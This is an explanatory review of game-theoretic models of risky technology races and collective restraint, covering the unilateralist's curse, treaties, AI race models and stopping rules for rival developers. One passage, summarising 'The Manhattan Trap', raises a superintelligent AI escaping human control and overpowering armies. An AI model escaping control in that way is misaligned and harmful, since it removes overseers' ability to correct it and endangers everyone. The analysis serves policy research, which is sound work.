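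Finally, the risks may have a common cause, as in "Castle Bravissimo". Ten users then create a total risk of 1 per cent, rather than the 9.6 per cent they would create if their risks were independent. But holding back does not reduce the risk once anyone else has gone ahead, and in a larger group it is more likely that someone will. Let *B* again be 0.5, which is too little to justify a 1 per cent risk. With one rival, a state does better to go ahead if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. With nine rivals that decide independently, it does better to go ahead if it thinks each is more than 7.4 per cent likely to do so, because the chance that at least one will is then more than 50 per cent.

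With a common cause, the problem therefore arises for technologies with smaller benefits. All ten users gain overall if *B* is greater than *qL*. If *B* is less than *qL*, they are in an assurance game, which requires more trust as the number of players grows.

People who work on dangerous technologies often argue that someone else will develop them anyway. Bostrom replies that a developer nearly always has some effect on when a discovery arrives, and even a month's delay could matter if the technology creates a significant risk every month until defences exist. He adds that if the work made no difference to the date, it would be a waste of time and money. That is a fair answer to a scientist who only wants the world to have the discovery, but it has less force against a state or firm that wants to own it, because the owner still gets *B*.

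### When one actor is enough

A group can make this kind of mistake even when all its members want only what is best for the world. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet alone by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth judges the effects more favourably and goes ahead.

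In their model, each actor's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful action to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one of *N* actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, an actor makes this mistake when its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that someone acts is then 29 per cent with two actors, 58 per cent with five, 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with twenty. No actor is biased, and the average estimate gets closer to the true value as the group grows. But whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the true value as actors are added.

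Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859. Australia had virtually no wild rabbits at the time, though many other people could have introduced them. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

The percentages above hold only if the governments' errors are independent. Governments that rely on the same scientific reports tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a wrong decision would stay at 16 per cent however many governments there were.

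An actor can correct for the curse by asking what the action is probably worth, given that everyone else has decided against it. When Bostrom and colleagues assumed that the true value was as likely to be positive as negative, the best rule for two actors was for each to act only if its own estimate exceeded 0.54, and for four actors the threshold was 1. Actors can also leave the decision to someone else. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), the same three researchers noted that even letting the group's tallest member decide would remove the bias towards action, though not that person's own errors. They preferred that people defer to existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone.

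Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions already control the problem in many cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch such dangers. He also doubts that one city would start geoengineering over the objections of the rest of the world, even if it could afford to. He expects the curse to matter most where institutions have had little chance to adapt, as with very rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He names future artificial intelligence as an example of all three.

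The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. But past cases are a weak guide to the worst ones, because the historical record can't include an act that ended civilization.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a treaty has a true value of +1 and all ten states must approve it, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly reject it. If six of the ten had to agree, the chance of approving the harmful action would fall to about 0.2 per cent, and the chance of rejecting the good treaty to about 1 per cent.

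Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, also proposed a vote, for cases where countries want different things. In a public-goods problem, free riders leave the work to others, so too little gets done. Geoengineering also creates the opposite problem, because it is so cheap that a state that felt endangered could do it alone. This "free driver" can impose its choice on everyone, even if it understands the effects correctly, because it may simply want a cooler planet than its neighbours do.

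In the 2012 working-paper version, Weitzman showed that a supermajority rule produces the best outcome for the countries as a group in his model. Suppose, for example, that each country loses 3 for every degree of cooling beyond what it wants, and 1 for every degree short of that. Further cooling reduces the total loss as long as more than three countries want it for each one that does not, so the best rule is to keep cooling only while at least 75 per cent of countries are in favour. The worse overshooting is compared with falling short, the larger the majority should be. Countries would still have to decide what to do if the free driver ignored the result.

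### Why it matters whether the threshold is known

In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett studied a danger that becomes catastrophic once total emissions pass a threshold. He found that if countries knew the threshold for certain, their prisoner's dilemma could become a coordination game, in which each country is willing to do its part if the others do theirs.

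In an invented example, ten countries can each use up to 10 units of a technology. Each unit is worth 1 to its user, and a catastrophe would cost every country 40. If everyone knows that the catastrophe will happen as soon as the total exceeds 50, using 5 units each is stable, because a country that used one more would gain 1 and lose 40. Using all 10 units each is also stable, because no single country could prevent the catastrophe by cutting back. A treaty only has to direct the countries to the better outcome, and none of them will have a reason to break it.

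Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, so that its average is still 50. Each unit used adds 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The added risk is an expected loss of 0.4 to the unit's user, which is less than the unit is worth, but a loss of 4 to the ten countries together. The countries are therefore back in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each uses all 10 units and the catastrophe is certain.

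Countries can still keep an agreement when the uncertainty is small. If the threshold is somewhere between 45 and 55, each unit beyond 45 adds 10 percentage points to the risk and gives its user an expected loss of 4. Countries that have agreed to stop at 45 therefore have good reason to do so. With these payoffs, agreement is possible until the range of possible thresholds is 40 units wide. Barrett found that uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less, because countries can use the expected loss. Laboratory experiments have since tested these predictions.

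The ten states that each add 1 per cent to the risk are in much the same position as countries facing a very uncertain threshold, since there is no single step they clearly need to avoid. New technologies are likely to pose the same problem, because nobody yet knows where the danger begins. Research that narrowed the range of possible thresholds could make a treaty easier to keep, even if it did not make the technology safer.

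### Treaties, local rules and world government

No world government can make states keep a treaty, so each state must find it worthwhile to join and comply. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett found that such a treaty could attract many members only when full cooperation brought little more benefit than acting separately. When the gain from cooperation was large, few countries would stay in.

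The ten-state example gives a similar result. If two states agreed to hold back while the other eight went ahead, they would be slightly worse off than with no treaty. Three would be better off, since each would expect to lose 6.8, compared with a net 7.6 if all ten went ahead. If one of the three withdrew, the other two would also withdraw, so all three have a reason to stay. A fourth state does better outside, where it keeps its gain of 2 and benefits from the others' restraint. The treaty therefore has three members, and the chance of disaster falls only from 9.6 to 6.8 per cent.

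Barrett proposes designing treaties that change the payoffs, for instance by restricting trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. The penalty only has to exceed a state's net gain from using the technology, so it need not match the size of the disaster. In the example that gain is about 1, and a slightly larger penalty would deter the state if it were sure to be imposed. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be twice as large. But if a technology were expected to bring lasting dominance, *B* would be much larger, and few penalties short of force could outweigh it.

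The users of a commons sometimes organise penalties themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom used examples to show that a commons did not always need private owners or central state control. Villagers in Törbel, Switzerland, had shared mountain pastures for centuries, and a rule from 1517 forbade any of them to send more cows to the mountain than he could feed over the winter. In the arrangements that lasted, it was clear who could use the resource, and users helped to make the rules. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small and rose with repeated offences.

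Great powers meet some of these conditions. They are few, they deal with each other for decades, and they can detect some kinds of weapons test. But work in a laboratory is easier to hide than extra cattle on a shared pasture. Penalties that start mild and increase over time also work only if the other users survive the first offence. They very probably will if each use carries a 1 per cent risk, but they may not survive a disarming strike.

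Bostrom argues that civilization needs something more reliable. With effective global governance, he says, the solution to "safe first strike" becomes trivial, because the world authority would forbid all states to use the technology destructively. It could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, then either send inspectors to check or keep its own arsenal in case any state rebuilt one. He does not think the authority would need power over most other international questions. A single superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would also be enough for his argument.

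Bostrom's main evidence is the Cold War. Both sides accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and they could have greatly reduced it by giving up most of their weapons. He estimates that the world spent well over 10 trillion dollars on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A more dangerous technology might make states more willing to cooperate, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat or refuse to join. A few reluctant countries can also delay an agreement for decades, and states may need protection very soon after discovering a danger. Bostrom accepts that the Montreal Protocol was a success, but sees little encouragement in the world's response to climate change.

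This evidence shows that states cannot be counted on to solve such problems, but they sometimes do, and the work of Ostrom and Barrett helps identify when. Bostrom wants protection against any technology that might come next, including one that is hard to monitor and leaves no chance to respond to a violation. A method that works only under favourable conditions would not be enough.

Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, there might be no rival system left to show that a better one was possible. Such a government could also lose touch with the public and suppress useful competition between states. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh these risks, and he says little about the risks because he thinks people already know them well. The economist Robin Hanson objected to that imbalance in a 2018 post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, arguing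 that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in future scenarios should look for new harms there too. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", since it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that call for less. Hanson also doubted that the harm a small group can do has been rising, but that bears more on Type-1 vulnerabilities than on the behaviour of great powers.

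Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technologies that threaten civilization are extremely unlikely to appear. He thinks nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He regards Bostrom's combination of mass surveillance and global governance as an extreme remedy, best considered only if the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is close. He worries mostly about surveillance, which is less relevant to a Type-2a vulnerability. He suspects there are other solutions but does not describe them.

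Nielsen also notes that markets provide too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. His example is artificial superintelligence, which each developer may have an incentive to build even if it creates an enormous collective risk. He discusses one standard remedy, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. In the ten-state example the tax would be about 9, so a state would use the technology only if it was worth more than 10 to it, which is also when the group as a whole would gain. A government can impose such a tax on firms in its territory, but states would have to agree to pay it, and each would do better if only the others agreed.

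## Theory: races in which speed is bought with safety

A developer can often choose how carefully to proceed as well as whether to proceed. Precautions take time, so a developer that wants the first-mover advantage may take fewer of them, even though an accident would also harm others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

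Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). They designed it for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but it fits any technology race with a large prize for finishing first.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses its safety level *s* once, before seeing the others' choices, on a scale from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

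A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who succeeds. If *e* is 0.4, a rival's success is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out people who are not in the race.

### How a leader gives up safety

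Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

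The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

For example, suppose the lead, Δ, is 0.2 and enmity, *e*, is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win with a level just under 0.6, which would be worth more to it than the 0.48 it would get by letting the leader win. If the leader chooses 0.5, winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the second team, so the leader is secure, but the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level at which the leader is secure is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

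The most capable team wins in all these cases. It takes risks only so that the second team has no reason to overtake it, so the competition creates danger without changing who wins.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines another method, in which firms promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less and the losers value some of what it gives away.

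Suppose that Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 1, and that the firms promise 90 per cent of the prize to causes whose success they regard as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formula, the promise lowers enmity to the equivalent of about 0.12, which is low enough for the leader to be completely safe. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.82, and the second firm's from 0 to 0.72. Both firms gain if they trust the winner to keep the promise, but a firm with such a powerful technology might be able to obstruct any court that tried to make it pay.

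### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster before anyone's capability is settled. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these results when *μ* is 2:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
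|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A larger *μ* makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking, which always lowers the danger or leaves it at zero. As *μ* approaches 0, teams take no precautions, because skipping them is almost the only way to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest favouring lines of research in which skipping precautions gives teams little advantage.

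Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The effect of information is more surprising. In the top row of the table, each of the two teams knows neither its own capability nor its rival's, so it thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise that chance by about 5 percentage points, an expected gain of about 0.05. But it would also create a 10 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.05. The team gains nothing by reducing safety, so both teams stay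 completely safe.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, three-quarters of their races are close enough that the leader gives up some safety. In the remaining quarter the leader can be completely safe, but it would have been completely safe without the information too. Knowledge can therefore only increase the danger here. It reveals how close the race is, whereas inspections in an assurance game show that a rival intends to hold back.

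Teams are sometimes safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own. With two teams, and *e* and *μ* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when each knows both. The chance is lowest, at 50 per cent, when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach, an effect the formulas omit.

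Emery-Xu, Park and Trager returned to this question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites that article as work on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. Armstrong and colleagues' result is therefore a poor basis for a general rule favouring secrecy.

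### When only the careless developer is at risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assumed instead that an accident harms only the developer who caused it, and found that a dangerous race could still occur.

In one model, two developers work through a series of steps towards a large prize. An unsafe developer is *v* times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability *p* of a setback in which it loses everything. If both are safe or both are unsafe, they finish together and share the prize. If only one is unsafe, it finishes first and takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback.

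When the prize is near, it matters far more than any earnings along the way. Counting the prize as 1 for each step a safe developer needs, the average payoffs per step are roughly:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − *p*)*v* | (1 − *p*)*v*/2 |

Both developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when the risk *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*, which is 33 per cent if unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Safe behaviour spread only when *p* was greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78 per cent in this example. Above that level, a developer does better to be safe if it thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the developers would all do better if everyone were safe, but they drift into unsafe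 work.

With these payoffs, a risk between 33 and 67 per cent creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Above 67 per cent, a developer does better by being safe if its rival is safe, which makes it an assurance game, but unsafe behaviour still tends to prevail up to 78 per cent. A developer may accept a 60 per cent chance of losing everything because staying safe against an unsafe rival would leave it with nothing. A strong enough first-mover advantage can therefore produce a dangerous race without any risk externality.

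Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They find that when the risk is below 33 per cent, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, so safety rules would reduce welfare. They report that their results also hold when the developers share the setback, but a setback that also harmed the public would justify rules at lower levels of risk. If the prize is very distant, income from each step matters more than winning, and safe behaviour does better. Developers may then be more cautious than is best for them as a group.

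Who competes with whom can also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. This made almost no difference when every developer had the same number of competitors, but unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had many competitors and most had few. They concluded that regulators might influence a whole industry through a few well-connected developers. This is less relevant to a race between two great powers, where there is no wider network to influence.

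### Followers who gamble and markets with many firms

A developer that expects a rival to win has less to lose by taking a risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in an experiment based on an AI race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

Making a technology safer may not make a race safer, because competitors may respond by taking more risks. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on competition between states, warns that this response, called risk compensation, can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

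Armstrong and colleagues' model can illustrate this. Suppose the second team would have to accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster to overtake a completely safe leader, and its enmity is 0.4. Overtaking is worth 0.5 to it and losing is worth 0.6, so it holds back and there is no danger. Safety research then makes shortcuts less dangerous, which cuts the chance of disaster from overtaking to 30 per cent and raises the value of overtaking to 0.7. If the leader does not react, the second team overtakes, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 30 per cent. If the leader lowers its own safety just enough to stay ahead, the chance is 25 per cent. If both teams were already taking every shortcut they could, the same research would reduce the danger, because they could not respond by taking more.

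The number of competitors affects both how much risk each firm takes and how the industry spends its money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) showed that dividing an industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

In a simple invented example, the chance of avoiding disaster equals the share of the industry's resources spent on safety, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. Each firm cares only about winning and surviving. In equilibrium, two equal firms devote half of their resources to speed, five devote 80 per cent and ten devote 90 per cent. A firm gets all the benefit of its own spending on speed but shares the benefit of its safety spending with every other firm, and its part of that benefit shrinks as firms become more numerous and smaller.

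Mergers would reduce the danger in this example, as they usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Neither calculation includes the harm a single dominant developer might do with its power.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

These models allow many degrees of risk, but the policy debate is often about a simpler choice between racing and restraint, and whether that choice is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

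Abraham and colleagues, writing for RAND, set out when each description applies. In their model, two countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from uncontrolled AI, misuse and conflict between great powers.

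If only one country accelerates, it raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is smaller.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2, so the gain from accelerating alone is 18 before subtracting *c*. Each country expects 70 if neither accelerates. If *c* is 10, accelerating alone brings 78, so both accelerate and each expects 60. If *c* is 25, accelerating alone brings only 63, so mutual restraint is stable.

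Even then, mutual acceleration is also stable. Once one country accelerates, each incurs *c*, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating and improves its chances. A country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than the gain divided by *c*. That threshold is 72 per cent in this example, but only 18 per cent if *c* is 100. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint even when they agree that the risks outweigh the rewards.

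This result depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. The assumption makes sense if the main danger is that a widely used method of building AI produces systems nobody can control, but less sense if each country's haste creates a separate chance of an accident. If the second country's acceleration added another 25 to the cost, each country would do better to keep the baseline pace whatever the other did, so neither would need to trust the other.

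### Whether a race would defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and say that these imply three dangers.

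The first is war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. This is a severe form of the preventive motive for war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid war, none promising. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race it. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. If the rival could steal the technology, it would be less likely to attack, but the lead would disappear.

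They also think a decisive advantage would make it harder to keep control of the AI. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene, so the advantage requires a very rapid leap in capability. That would leave little time to improve methods of control, and a system able to defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control.

The remaining danger is to the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign powers. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

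Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint to winning, which makes the race an assurance game. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and holding back alone 0. (Their printed table matches this description only if each cell lists the second state's payoff first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent sure that its rival will. Inspections could be far from perfect and still give it that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman expect that satellites could spot the enormous data centres such a project would need, but grant that spreading the work over many sites could make detection harder.

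Their example shows how an assurance game can still lead to a race. Suppose the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will develop it. If American leaders think Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. They would hold back if the chance of China developing it fell below 10 per cent.

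The argument's main weakness is that it ranks mutual restraint above winning. If a state wants only security, and has it under mutual restraint, even a small risk of catastrophe makes winning worse. But suppose a state also values dominance for its own sake. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would race against a restrained rival if its gain from dominance were more than a ninth of its loss from catastrophe. Two such states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone would not stop them from racing. Leaders may also see the concentration of power at home as a benefit if they expect to hold that power.

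*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches an almost opposite conclusion. It models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would harm all sides, and finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. In what the paper calls a "suicide region", players deploy early even though they expect to end up worse off, and greater risk enlarges this region. The result is easiest to understand if a state expects its rival to deploy anyway. The danger then exists whatever the state does, as in "Castle Bravissimo", so only the prize affects its decision.

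Other work finds more room for restraint. Root found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, to his models could create conditions for cooperation. *The Selfish Moratorium* summarizes the argument by Roussel and colleagues (2026) that racing is not always the dominant strategy and that self-interest can favour a moratorium. Models in which rivals can watch each other and respond, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), add further possibilities for restraint.

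Governments may disagree about the facts that decide which model applies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so states may form different views of who is ahead. They also report James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, states lose their strongest reason to race and their strongest reason to attack a rival's project. But an ordinary economic or military lead could still be worth more to each country than its share of the risk, as in the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma.

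Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American decision to race might provoke the Chinese effort that American leaders fear.

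## Theory: races over time, and when rivals stop

Most of the race models described so far let each side choose only once. A real race can last for years, and a developer that stops may lead its rival to stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) studies two firms that can watch each other. Each firm advances its technology at the same steady speed until it stops, and it cannot start again. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

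### The stopping rule

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue. A little more development would raise all the second firm's future profits by some percentage, but might lose them all. The firm should stop once the percentage gain from another year of development falls to the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of losing those profits. If another year would raise its profits by 8 per cent, it should continue at a hazard rate of 7 per cent and stop at 9 per cent. The discount rate does not affect this choice, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits.

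An invented example of the kind Fudenberg and Koh use shows how far competition can push the technology. Two firms divide a market. Each year that a firm develops the technology makes a given market share worth 3 per cent more to it, and a one-year lead raises the ratio of its share to its rival's by about 10 per cent. When the firms are level, a firm that advances while its rival stands still gains 8 per cent a year, 3 from the higher value of its share and 5 from winning customers. The hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and doubles every four years, so after 12 years it reaches 8 per cent, equal to that gain.

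At that point, either firm would stop if the other did. Each knows that it can end the race by stopping, so both stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology never advances past that point in any equilibrium, as long as each firm sees immediately when the other stops and is sure that the other is rational.

The lower limit is when a firm would stop if its rival had never started. After ten years, such a firm would have 73 per cent of the market and few customers left to win. Another year would be worth about 5.7 per cent to it, which is also the hazard by then. In this example, the race lasts between 10 and 12 years, and the chance of disaster during it is between 24 and 33 per cent.

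If the firms could make a binding agreement to stop on the same day, they would stop much earlier. When both advance together, neither wins customers from the other, so each gains only the 3 per cent from growth by continuing for another year. They would therefore stop when the hazard reaches 3 per cent, which happens after a little over six years, when the accumulated chance of disaster is 11 per cent. Competition keeps them racing well past the date both would prefer, even when they have perfect information.

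### Slow detection and low trust

The upper limit depends on each firm knowing that its rival will see it stop. Suppose instead that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until the rival learns of the stop, it keeps gaining on the firm that stopped first, and the danger continues.

In another example, a year of development raises a firm's own profit by 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by 6 per cent. The hazard of disaster is a constant 20 per cent a year, and firms discount future profits at 5 per cent a year. If both stop now, each keeps its current profit for good, which is worth 20 years' profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each can expect 4.8 years' profit. A firm that stops while its rival keeps racing can expect 3.2 years' profit.

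By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing forever is an equilibrium here only if a firm takes more than 32 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. Even then, stopping together is also an equilibrium. With shorter delays, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second because it gains ground on a rival that has already stopped. They may therefore keep racing for a while, but the time they waste shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

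Distrust does more harm. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has a 20 per cent chance of being rational and an 80 per cent chance of never stopping. The table gives the value of four plans, in years of current profit. The first two apply when a rational rival intends to stop today, and the last two when a rational rival will race until it sees the other firm stop.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Stop today, as a rational rival will | Continue until there is proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race on |
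|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 6.6 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 years | 6.6 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 6.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

If confirming that a rival has stopped takes eight years, two rational firms that plan to stop today will do so, because waiting for proof would take too long. If confirmation takes five years, waiting for proof is better. But if both firms wait, neither ever sees proof, and in every equilibrium they race until disaster. If confirmation takes two years, a firm does better to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

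Better monitoring can therefore do harm at first. It makes checking on a rival before stopping easier, which undermines a plan to stop together, and it must be faster still to make stopping first worthwhile. Even with a two-year delay, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most 49 per cent. That limit would fall to 3 per cent if each thought the other 50 per cent likely to be rational. If each thought the other less than about 9 per cent likely to be rational, they would race to disaster even with instant detection.

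An inspection system that is only moderately fast may thus be worse than none for two rivals who deeply distrust each other but have managed to agree on a date. Monitoring does this harm only when trust is low, which in this example means that each firm thinks its rival is less than about 22 per cent likely to be rational.

### Pacing development to match safety

A firm can also slow down without stopping. The same two economists model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm can choose any speed up to a maximum, pause, and start again. Safety methods improve at a steady rate, *g*, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that current safety methods can handle. Above that level, both firms are in danger, even during a pause, until safety methods catch up.

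Firms that race develop at full speed, while firms that pace develop only as fast as safety work keeps up. Let *α* be the proportional rise in a firm's profit from a year of its own full-speed development, *β* the proportional fall from a year of its rival's, and *g* the pacing speed as a fraction of full speed. Suppose that *α* is 0.10, *β* is 0.06 and *g* is 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4 per cent a year until disaster strikes. If both pace, their profits grow by 2 per cent a year and there is no danger. Racing adds 2 percentage points to annual growth, so both firms prefer pacing if the hazard of racing is more than 2 per cent a year. In general, both prefer pacing when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

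With a discount rate of 5 per cent, for example, joint pacing is worth 33 years of current profit, while joint racing at a hazard of 3 per cent is worth 25 years. For cases where the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the rising one.

Each firm controls only its own speed, so this comparison does not settle what the firms will do. The equilibria depend on whether a firm acting alone would gain by breaking away from pacing, and whether it would gain by breaking away from a race.

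A firm that races while its rival paces takes the lead alone. It faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much profit. If the hazard is below 2 per cent, the firm always does better by breaking away, so joint pacing cannot last. If the hazard is above 2 per cent, the firm does worse by breaking away, as long as its rival sees the change at once and races in response. So when capabilities are visible, the same cutoff determines both whether firms prefer joint pacing and whether it is an equilibrium.

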